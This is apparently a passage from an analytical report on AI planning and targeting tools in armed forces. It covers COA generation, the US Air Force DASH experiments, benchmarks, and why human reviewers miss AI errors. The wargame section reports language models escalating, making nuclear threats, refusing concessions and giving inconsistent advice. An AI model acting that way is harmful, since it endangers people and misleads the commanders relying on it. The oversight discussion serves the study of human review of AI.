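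The directive does not mention machine-written text. According to The Cipher Brief, CIA analysts are still working out how to evaluate and cite insights from AI, and how much confidence to place in them. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in the same outlet, argues that the standards suit an age of scarce secrets and long written reports, and calls for modernising them while keeping their core principles. The rules on source quality and assumptions seem among the most worth keeping, because a weak source can be harder to notice in a fluent draft than in a clumsy one.

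ODNI requires every agency to review its products against the standards. A reviewer with only the finished report can check whether "likely" appears where it should. The reviewer needs the original reports, and time to read them, to find out whether the finished report states an unconfirmed claim as fact or omits a warning.

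## Generating courses of action and checking them

Once a staff has restated its mission, it has to decide which units do what, where and when. Software can produce these courses of action (COAs) by calculation, by trial and error in a simulator, or by having a language model write them. In their proposal *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean defence researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) explain that secrecy keeps most technical details and test results of armed forces' own systems out of public view. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how well these systems work, and the public evidence comes mainly from research prototypes and a series of US Air Force experiments.

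### Matching assets to tasks

The calculation method is called optimisation. Planners first estimate how likely each asset is to complete each task, and a program called a solver then finds the best overall combination. Here is an invented example with three aircraft and three tasks:

| | Destroy the radar | Cut the bridge | Hit the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Aircraft B | 85% | 30% | 20% |
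| Aircraft C | 40% | 50% | 45% |

A planner who starts with the best single match sends A to the radar. The best remaining match is C for the bridge, which leaves B with the depot. This plan completes 1.6 tasks on average (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2). The solver sends A to the bridge, B to the radar and C to the depot, which completes 2.1 on average. Three aircraft and three tasks allow only six assignments, but ten of each allow 3.6 million, and a solver can find the best one without trying them all.

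Planners can also give the solver hard limits, such as a maximum range, and it will not return a plan that breaks them. But the solver relies entirely on the numbers in the table. Suppose cloud has cut aircraft A's chance of success against the bridge to 10 percent, but the table still lists 80 percent. The solver's plan would now complete 1.4 tasks on average, while two of the combinations it rejected would complete 1.65.

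### Trial and error in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program runs through thousands of simulated battles and gradually favours the actions that scored the most points. It can find sequences of actions that a table of percentages cannot represent, such as threatening one bridge to draw defenders away from another.

*AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a prototype for urgent tactical decisions, reports that simulating outcomes in near real time is feasible, but that training a program to generate courses of action by pure reinforcement learning takes prohibitively long. Combining it with imitation learning, in which the program copies recorded decisions, looked promising, but the full evaluation is still to come.

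The results also may not carry over to new situations. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, point out that these programs learn within a fixed list of actions and a fixed scoring rule, so they may do badly when they face a new weapon or a different deployment. A force would then have to retrain the program, possibly during a war.

### How COA-GPT drafted a plan

A language model avoids that training because it can read a description of the new situation. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, showed how this could work. The two researchers, from the US Army Research Laboratory, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in five steps:

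1. A standing prompt gives the model the role of a commander's assistant. It contains excerpts from doctrine and two commands that the model may give to a unit, which are to move to a place while fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.
2. The commander supplies the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their coordinates. One version of the system also takes a map image.
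3. Within seconds, the model returns one or more plans. Each has a name, a summary and a command for every friendly unit.
4. Software draws the plan on a map. The commander comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the plan.
5. After the commander approves it, software converts the commands into moves in a simulator and runs the battle several times.

The researchers tested the system in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. For each version of the system, the model wrote five plans and the researchers ran each plan ten times. A force earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that retreated across a bridge or was destroyed.

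Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier reinforcement-learning programs, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After two rounds of comments, the best version scored 3.4 percent lower than a human expert.

The human comments contained some of the tactics, which makes that result less impressive. One comment specified which unit should hold a particular bridge and how to split the rest of the force between two enemy artillery units. The enemy was also easy to plan against, because the model had the enemy's exact positions and the enemy units stayed in fixed defences or flew a fixed patrol. The game is mostly deterministic, so running a plan ten times adds little information, and each average depends largely on five plans.

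COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this happened because it gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the human expert and the other programs could give new orders throughout the battle. The scoring rule also did little to discourage losses. It added as many points when a unit crossed a bridge as it subtracted when that unit was destroyed, whereas a real commander would probably give more weight to the loss.

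The prompt also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. The model generates these explanations too, and a model can write a convincing one for a plan that would fail. The sample plan in the researchers' own prompt shows how easily people miss errors of detail. It gives the aviation unit a command with the infantry unit's identification number, and it uses a "move" command that is not on the permitted list. A simple program could have found both mistakes.

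### Planning systems since COA-GPT

Newer systems divide the work into stages and add separate checks. In the system Huang and colleagues built at Zhengzhou University in China, one component finds routes, another assesses the situation, a third assigns actions to each unit, and a validator checks the result against fixed limits. A simulator then runs the plan against an opposing program, which predicts where the most important units will move and directs its fire accordingly.

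In the researchers' own simulator, a method that plans in stages raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut operational cost by 41.7 percent compared with a language model that wrote the plan in one step. These results support planning in stages, but they don't show how the plans would perform outside that simulator.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine language models on military decisions and found that the decisions were substantially worse in cities than in open country or desert. Models small enough to run on a device in the field scored below 0.25 in all but the simplest scenarios. When the enemy was overwhelmingly stronger, models often withdrew too early or proposed aggressive manoeuvres that were mathematically impossible. A program can catch impossible manoeuvres, but someone who understands the battle has to judge whether a withdrawal came too early.

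### A plan that breaks three rules

Suppose a language model drafts this plan: "At 06:00 two strike aircraft take off and fly 500 kilometres to the enemy's ammunition depot. Other aircraft jam the local radars while the strike aircraft destroy the depot with infrared-guided bombs." The plan reads well, and a tired officer might approve it.

A rule-based checker is an ordinary program that compares each part of a plan with stored data. With invented figures, its report on this plan might look like this:

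| Check | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 1,000 km at 5 kg per km, plus a reserve of 600 kg, comes to 5,600 kg. Each aircraft carries 5,000 kg. | Fail, 600 kg short |
| Timing | At 1,000 km/h the aircraft arrive at 06:30. The jamming lasts from 06:10 to 06:25. | Fail, 5 minutes late |
| Sensor | The bombs home in on heat and need a clear view of the target. The forecast is thick low cloud. | Fail |

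The model can revise and resubmit the plan, but fixing one part can break another. Suppose the new draft adds a tanker to solve the fuel problem, moves take-off to 05:50 and switches to satellite-guided bombs, which work through cloud. Refuelling takes 15 minutes, so the aircraft arrive at 06:35 and miss the jamming by even more. The checker has to test the whole plan again after every change. With take-off at 05:35, the aircraft arrive at 06:20 and the plan passes.

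Real plans contain many more details than this, so small errors ruin many of them. If a plan has 30 requirements and the planner meets each one 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 55 percent of plans meet all 30. A checker can test each draft against all 30 requirements in well under a second.

An automated checker can only test what someone has written a rule for and supplied data on. If the weather field is blank, a badly designed checker will skip the sensor test that depends on it and report no failure. A safer design treats missing data as a failure and asks a person to supply them.

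### A plan that passes every rule

The corrected plan has enough fuel, good timing and suitable bombs, but it may still be a serious mistake. Suppose the enemy moved its ammunition out of the depot last year and a relief agency now stores food there. The strike would hit a food warehouse even though every calculation about the flight was correct. Someone would have to question the target record, rather than the plan, to find the error.

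Now suppose the ammunition is still there, and the commander's order was to "stop the depot supplying the front this week". She chose those words because her troops will reach the depot on Friday and need the fuel stored beside it. Destroying the depot would satisfy the literal order but ruin her plan. Blocking the road for a few days would be better. A programmer could write a rule that protects the fuel, but only after somebody understood why the commander wanted it.

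A rule-based checker also doesn't predict how the enemy will respond. The depot's defenders may notice the jamming, realise that an attack is coming and launch fighters. A simulator can help, but Huang and colleagues explain that opponents in many simulators follow fixed scripts and cannot adapt to the plan, so the test can be too easy. An opponent that adapts is a harder test, provided testers have shown that the simulator resembles real combat.

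A simulated enemy is based on somebody's beliefs about the real one. Park and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions of what the enemy will do can make plans fail. If the simulator uses the same predictions as the planning software, the plan will tend to pass even when those predictions are wrong.

### The first DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning software with military staff in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They were meant to develop prototypes that speed up battle management decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that after DASH-1 in 2025, the Air Force claimed AI had made planning seven times faster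 without adding mistakes.

At DASH-2 in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools for "matching effectors", or choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target that someone has already identified. This task is much narrower than planning a brigade's attack. One participant told DefenseScoop that it could still involve combining a bomb on one aircraft with a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft and a data link (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*).

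Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, told reporters that staff had produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. By those figures, the software produced a set of options 120 times faster than staff did, and Breaking Defense calculated that it produced individual options at 400 times the human rate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, "sixteen-fold faster", with thirty times as many solutions. His figure may include the time people spent reading and choosing, but he did not explain how the team measured it.

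Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Each company averaged over 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds.

Accounts of how good these solutions were seem to conflict. Henley said in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". General Claude said the COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. Both accounts could be right if the staff made mistakes at a similar rate.

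At the same error rate, generating more courses of action produces more invalid ones. Henley reported that one company could have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent by changing a single algorithm. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions include 1,800 invalid ones. A staff that writes three courses of action at the same error rate has about one invalid plan to find.

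Nobody would read all 6,000 recommendations. The software ranked them, so it would be more useful to know the share of valid ones among the top few, which the Air Force has not published. A good ranking might have kept most of the invalid recommendations from reaching a person. But the company's proposed fix would have removed more than two-thirds of the invalid ones, so most of them had the same cause. If the ranking had the same flaw, several of the top options could have been wrong in the same way.

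### DASH-3 and the 97 percent result

In autumn 2025, DASH-3 moved on to generating complete battle COAs, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's COAs were viable and tactically valid. Staff typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their COAs met the same standard.

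Ohlund gave some reasons for this gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages of material to read beforehand, including spreadsheets of weapon data, and often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

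The company with the best tool had prepared the same material by putting all the data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. A wartime headquarters may not have anyone free to do that each time new documents arrive.

A staff that planned well could still have produced viable plans only 48 percent of the time. If each plan had 30 independent requirements, as in the earlier example, people would reach that rate by meeting each requirement 97.6 percent of the time. Software would need to meet each one 99.9 percent of the time to reach 97 percent. If the staff mostly failed by forgetting a missile's range, a rule-based checker might have closed much of the gap without any AI, but the published results do not include a group of people who used one.

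Comparing the best of seven tools with the staff average is also misleading, because the best of several scores is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each had an 85 percent chance of solving any one of 20 problems, the highest of their seven scores would average about 95 percent. The Air Force has not said how the other tools did, so readers cannot tell whether 97 percent was typical or exceptional.

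The official account leaves out other information that readers would need to judge the result:

- It does not define "viable" or "tactically valid", or describe how assessors scored the COAs and whether they knew which ones came from software.
- It gives no number of problems, COAs or human teams. If the staff had produced only 25 COAs, 48 percent would mean 12.
- It does not give a viability figure for staff working with the software, which is how a headquarters would use it.

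The DASH simulations also did not fully include weather. Organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The only specific error that General Claude described from DASH-2 involved cloud, so the improvement from DASH-2 to DASH-3 does not show that the tools had learned to choose suitable sensors.

Ohlund said his team had not observed any hallucinations. That is encouraging, but a COA can fail without containing invented facts, as in the infrared weapon example. He also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating COAs was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

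### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the support needed to carry it out (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This setup is closer to real planning because mistakes can pass from one tool to the next.

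The Air Force has released no viability figures for MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time with the tool. Some of that gain may have come from the team's extra week of practice rather than from the tool.

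In another DASH round, held in July, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate COAs rapidly, according to a photo caption in U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the organisers also changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. This is a useful addition because such a change can make a plan illegal minutes after the software writes it.

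The official account of the July round gives no figures for speed, accuracy or viability, although the Air Force measured performance and laboratory software showed the results to companies and operators after each trial. Ohlund said that future experiments would continue to focus on game theory and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. This will make a single viability percentage even harder to interpret, since experts may disagree about which plans should pass.

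### What COA-Bench measures

Researchers outside the military have also tried to score COAs automatically. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, introduced COA-Bench, a set of 50 invented scenarios in which a "Blue" side plans against a "Red" one. A program assembles each plan from standard parts, such as actions, targets and priorities. The benchmark then gives the plan a quality score:

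quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

A plan with effectiveness of 0.8, cost of 0.4 and risk of 0.3 scores 0.22. To compare two opposing plans, the benchmark uses:

Blue's advantage = (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) / 4

If Red's plan scores 0.10, Blue's advantage is 0.53. A value of 0.5 means that the plans are equally good on this measure.

The main experiment tested how Blue did when Red could choose from more responses. With one randomly generated response, Blue's average advantage was 0.516. When Red generated eight and used the one with the highest quality score, Blue's advantage fell to 0.485. In a simple combat calculation, Blue's wins also fell, from 46 out of 50 battles to 41.

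The experiment illustrates that a plan can look good only because nobody has tried hard to defeat it. But part of the result follows from the arithmetic. Choosing the highest-scoring of several random plans almost always raises Red's average score, and Blue's advantage falls automatically when Red's score rises. The experiment does not show that Red's chosen plan would be better in a real war.

The quality score also does not show whether a plan would work. No military experts graded the plans, and the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the benchmark's defaults. Vidra and colleagues acknowledge that their measures might reward plans that experts would reject. They compared simple programs that sample plans at random and did not evaluate a language model, so the results provide no evidence about the planners that armed forces are now buying.

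The researchers also found a bug. The software stored a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed but didn't use it, so a test of whether framing affected the plans returned exactly zero. Someone who saw only that number could have concluded that the planner was resistant to biased wording. After the researchers fixed the bug, the effect was 0.066. They publish their code and the results for each scenario, which makes such mistakes easier to find than they would be in the DASH results.

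### Many options or many versions of one

A program can produce 300 solutions to one problem by combining ten aircraft, six types of bomb and five take-off times, all for the same attack on the same depot. Doctrine requires courses of action to differ in more than detail, so these 300 may count as only one.

In COA-Bench, when the program generated eight plans, an average of only 2.16 were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan in the set was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The other six or so were worse by the benchmark's own measures. They might still be useful as backups, but a commander with little time would gain nothing from reading them.

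Options that look different can also depend on the same assumption. Suppose a staff has ten plans, each with a 60 percent chance of success. If the plans succeeded or failed independently, all ten would fail about once in 10,000 times. But if every plan needs the same bridge, and there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy has destroyed it, the chance that all ten fail is at least 30 percent. Adding a hundred more plans that use the bridge would not bring that chance below 30 percent.

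A staff could test for this by removing one thing at a time, such as the bridge, a satellite link or good weather, and counting the plans that still work. If none do, the staff needs a different idea. Software could run this test, although somebody would first have to list the assumptions, including those that seem too obvious to mention.

Human comments can narrow the range of plans too. In the COA-GPT experiment, each round of comments raised the average score and made the scores more alike. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in scores to differences among the plans, so the comments probably made the plans more similar. That is good if the commander understands the situation but dangerous otherwise.

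Software can sometimes suggest options people would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. DASH-2 made him consider satellites, which could investigate without putting a crew in danger. One such option may be more useful than 300 combinations of familiar aircraft and bombs.

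### Escalation and inconsistent advice

A language model may leave out some options because of how it tends to behave in a crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose. Those models are now well out of date, though Johansson and Riihonen were still citing warnings about disproportionate escalation in late 2025.

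*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. The models chose actions from a numbered scale, where 450 was the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 was full strategic nuclear war. All the models made nuclear threats. They crossed the tactical threshold less often, and full nuclear war was rare. The simulation could randomly make an action more severe than the model had chosen. In two games, this raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

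The models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. They de-escalated only by becoming less aggressive. The study suggests that training may have made it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that the models treated any concession as a disaster for their reputation. It does not establish which explanation is right.

Playing a national leader is a different task from matching bombs to targets, so these results do not predict how a tool like those in DASH would behave. They are more relevant to higher-level plans, where waiting, negotiating or withdrawing may be the best choice. If a model never offers those options, the commander could receive ten well-written plans that all continue the attack. *WARBENCH* also found that some models withdrew too early when outmatched, so a general instruction to be less aggressive could make some advice worse. *The Nuclear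 Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about nuclear proliferation and arms control.

A model's advice can also change when nothing important in the situation has changed. In another study from 2024, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth repeatedly asked models for written advice in a simulated military crisis and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. All the models were inconsistent. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could affect the answer more than the software's built-in randomness did. More recent tests on intelligence tasks have found similar problems.

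A single answer doesn't show whether a model would give different advice if asked again. Suppose a model recommends attacking 60 percent of the time and waiting 40 percent of the time, given the same facts. If three headquarters each ask it once, there is a 72 percent chance that they will not all get the same advice. Each will receive a confident explanation of why its plan is best. Asking the model ten times, with the question worded differently each time, would probably reveal the split, but not which recommendation was right. A model that gave the same answer all ten times could still be wrong.

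## Human review when there is too much to check

Asking a model the same question ten times is cheap, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the answer. Armed forces rely on that person to stop the software's mistakes. A reviewer is therefore one more stage in the chain, with an error rate that a force can measure. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and the rest move on to the next stage:

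errors passed = errors presented × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose software makes 5,000 nominations a day at 95 percent precision, so 250 are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, 100 get past them. Developers then raise precision to 99 percent, which leaves only 50 wrong nominations. But errors are now so rare that reviewers stop expecting them, and the catch rate falls to 30 percent. All these figures are illustrative:

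| Precision | Errors presented | Catch rate | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 250 | 60% | 100 |
| 99% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 30% | 35 |

The better software still lets fewer errors through. But a planner who assumed the catch rate would stay at 60 percent would expect 20 errors a day and get 35.

Reviewers also reject some correct nominations. If they reject 4 percent of them, then at 99 percent precision the force loses 198 real targets a day while its reviewers catch 15 errors. It loses about 13 real targets for each error caught. This may be worthwhile if the errors are clinics and the real targets are parked lorries, but probably not if the real targets are launchers about to fire.

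An overall catch rate can also hide a type of error that reviewers usually miss. Suppose 200 of the 250 errors are lorries labelled as launchers, and reviewers catch 70 percent of those because the picture shows the mistake. The other 50 are buildings with outdated records, and reviewers catch only 20 percent because the picture shows an ordinary building. Reviewers then catch 150 of the 250 errors, or 60 percent, but miss 40 of the 50 mislabelled buildings. The reviewers of the Minab target could not have found the error if they consulted only the faulty database entry.

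A headquarters could estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the real nominations, as airport security does when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A log of rejections isn't enough, because it doesn't show which of the accepted nominations were wrong. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the range to between 53 and 67 percent. The software would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on them.

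### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can lead a person to act on wrong advice or to overlook something because the machine gave no alert. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) measured the second kind of error in a simulated flying task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves.

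People also get worse at watching for rare events as time passes. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial and had to press a key when it took an occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Even without fatigue, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures, similar to luggage scans, for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

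Someone who reviews nominations at 99 percent precision is also looking for one error in a hundred. In the invented example, the catch rate drops from 60 percent to 30 percent. Wolfe and colleagues also measured a drop, but a less steep one. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which similarly found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automated aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

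Trusting an automated system too little can also cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 the error was too much trust. Mistaken identifications by Patriot air-defence systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' established practice was to defer to the automated settings.

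### Experiments with aircraft identification

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

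After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten test rounds, each with a 7- or 10-second limit and some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

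The researchers' statistical model estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more trusting, until they learn enough to be careful. People who were more confident in the task also switched less often. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right.

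Half of the advice was correct, so switching was not necessarily an error. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew least about AI were about as likely to switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Among those who knew most, nearly 70 percent of such switches corrected a mistake.

In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated that wrong AI advice led cadets to change their answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

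The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference. This is some evidence that military education helps, though other explanations are possible. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had made AI far more familiar.

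The 8.3 percent rate of following wrong advice counts only cadets who switched their answers to match it. It leaves out cases where a cadet's first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice agreed with it, so it does not imply that the cadets caught 91.7 percent of errors.

The figures for wrongful rejection are even harder to use. The study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and describes these as trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials casts doubt on that description. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 524 trials. The study counts 516. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those trials. The total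 therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. The study's scoring would count these as rejections of correct advice. If so, the 44.4 percent can't be used as a false-rejection rate.

Both experiments also made errors easier to catch than they would be in real work. The advice was wrong half the time, so participants had good reason to stay vigilant. There were only ten aircraft, and each person had formed an opinion before seeing the advice. A reviewer in the eleventh hour of a shift, whose software has been right 400 times in a row, may do much worse. The design also could not test what happens when the software fails to raise an alert.

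### Reviewers at work

Manson's artillery targeter, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", is the best-known example of how people review Maven's output. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, quotes the officer as agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato". A long run of acceptances does not prove that he was careless, because if 99 percent of the nominations were correct, a perfect reviewer would also accept 99 out of 100. The account is worrying because he worked quickly and could see little of the machine's reasons, so he might have accepted the incorrect nomination in the same way.

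By contrast, Maven's first users, a special operations team in Somalia, disconnected the system. The algorithms flagged too many things, and their boxes flickered on and off because the software assessed each video frame separately. Kraus reports that even after a contractor helped the team find uses for it, more than half of its detections were wrong. War on the Rocks makes the general point that operators bypass systems they don't trust. The two accounts involve different people doing different work, but they fit the experiments, in which people relied more on advice they believed was reliable.

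The contractor's work in Somalia also included the display. Manson told Hendrix that the team had to choose between marking a person with a box and covering the person with a coloured blob. A blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder, and a reviewer could then miss it even with ten minutes to check each person.

Manson also reports that in 2023 and 2024, the developers of the Maven Smart System described a decision cycle with humans at six points. The software was replacing them at three points and reducing their role to supervision at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike, and the military maintains that this is always the case, according to GZERO Media. But the commander depends on earlier checks that fewer people now make.

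No armed force appears to have published what share of errors its reviewers catch. The US Air Force may be able to calculate this. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork with the software during DASH-2, Henley reported. The published results cover speed, the number of solutions and overall accuracy, but not how many of the software's invalid recommendations the operators rejected.

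### The dispute over Lavender

The most detailed allegations about rushed review concern Israel's Lavender system, which the magazine +972 described in April 2024. The magazine's sources said the random sample behind the system's 90 percent accuracy figure contained several hundred names. That is enough to estimate the share of correct names to within three or four percentage points. But the estimate applies only to the list as it was when the sample was taken, and it is reliable only if the officers who checked the names could tell which were correct.

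According to +972, the 20-second checks served mainly to make sure that the target was a man. A check like that can find only one kind of error. Suppose 10 names in every 100 are wrong, and 2 of those 10 belong to women. A reviewer who never misjudged anyone's sex would remove those 2 and pass the other 98, including 8 that are wrong. The reviewer would catch 20 percent of the errors, and spending longer on the same check would not raise that figure.

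In a statement The Guardian published, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military's rule that analysts must examine each target independently does not settle the dispute, because it does not show how long they spend on each one.

A footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. It argues that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. The footnote does not say how long reviews took. If its argument is right, the commanders' choice of how much error to tolerate mattered most, and the speed of review mattered less than the early reports implied. The Israeli military does not appear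 to have published its sample or any record of review times.

### Ways to spend scarce attention

A force with too few reviewers can rank nominations by the harm a mistake would cause and spend more review time on those at the top. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 nominations are in towns and contain 25 of the 250 errors. Moving reviewers' time from open country to the towns raises the share of errors caught in towns from 60 to 80 percent and lowers it elsewhere from 60 to 40 percent. Reviewers then miss 140 errors instead of 100, but only 5 in towns instead of 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a mistake in a town would be. The ranking also needs accurate data on where civilians are, so an unrecorded school in a military compound might get only a short check. The case for ranking rests on this kind of arithmetic, and there seem to be no published experiments that test it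 with targeting staff.

Reviewers could instead concentrate on the cases the software is least certain about. A Swedish breast-screening trial provides good evidence for a version of this. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) studied about 80,000 women and used a program's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. Compared with the standard two readings, this cut the reading workload by 44 percent, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.1. However, at least one person still looked at every scan. A force that reviewed only uncertain nominations would let confident errors through unchecked, such as a combine harvester that a model labels a launcher with 95 percent confidence. Enemies also build decoys to cause that kind of error. Random audits could reveal some of these mistakes afterwards.

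The strongest experimental support is for making people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar methods, such as making people wait for the advice or ask for it, with 199 people choosing ingredients for healthier meals. As a group, the methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing the advice with an explanation did. People still sometimes followed wrong advice, and they gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped most. A 2025 review that *What is Human in Judgment?* cites also favours designs that make people verify the output independently. Horowitz and Kahn had everyone in their experiments answer before seeing the machine's answer, so their results cannot show how much this helped.

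An analyst checking imagery could write down what a picture shows before seeing the machine's label. This works for checking a nomination, but not for searching a million pictures to find one. It also takes time, so a headquarters that wanted a thousand decisions an hour would be tempted to drop it.

A second reviewer is more likely to help when working separately from the first. If each catches 60 percent of errors independently, only 16 percent get past both, so 40 of the 250 errors pass instead of 100. If either reviewer can reject a nomination, the share of correct nominations they reject also rises, from 4 to nearly 8 percent. And if both trust the same label or rely on the same database, they may miss the same errors. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as individuals.

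The force can also limit how many nominations the software makes. With 2,500 a day at 95 percent precision, reviewers face 125 errors and have twice as long for each nomination. Even if their catch rate stayed at 60 percent, only 50 errors would pass, and at 75 percent about 31 would. However, some real targets would have to wait. Experiments support the benefit of extra review time only indirectly. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and also put people under time pressure, so the difference cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

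### Is it judgement if the reviewer cannot see the grounds?

Each of these methods relies on a reviewer being able to tell a good nomination from a bad one. Some critics doubt that reviewers exercise any judgement when they cannot examine the grounds for a recommendation.

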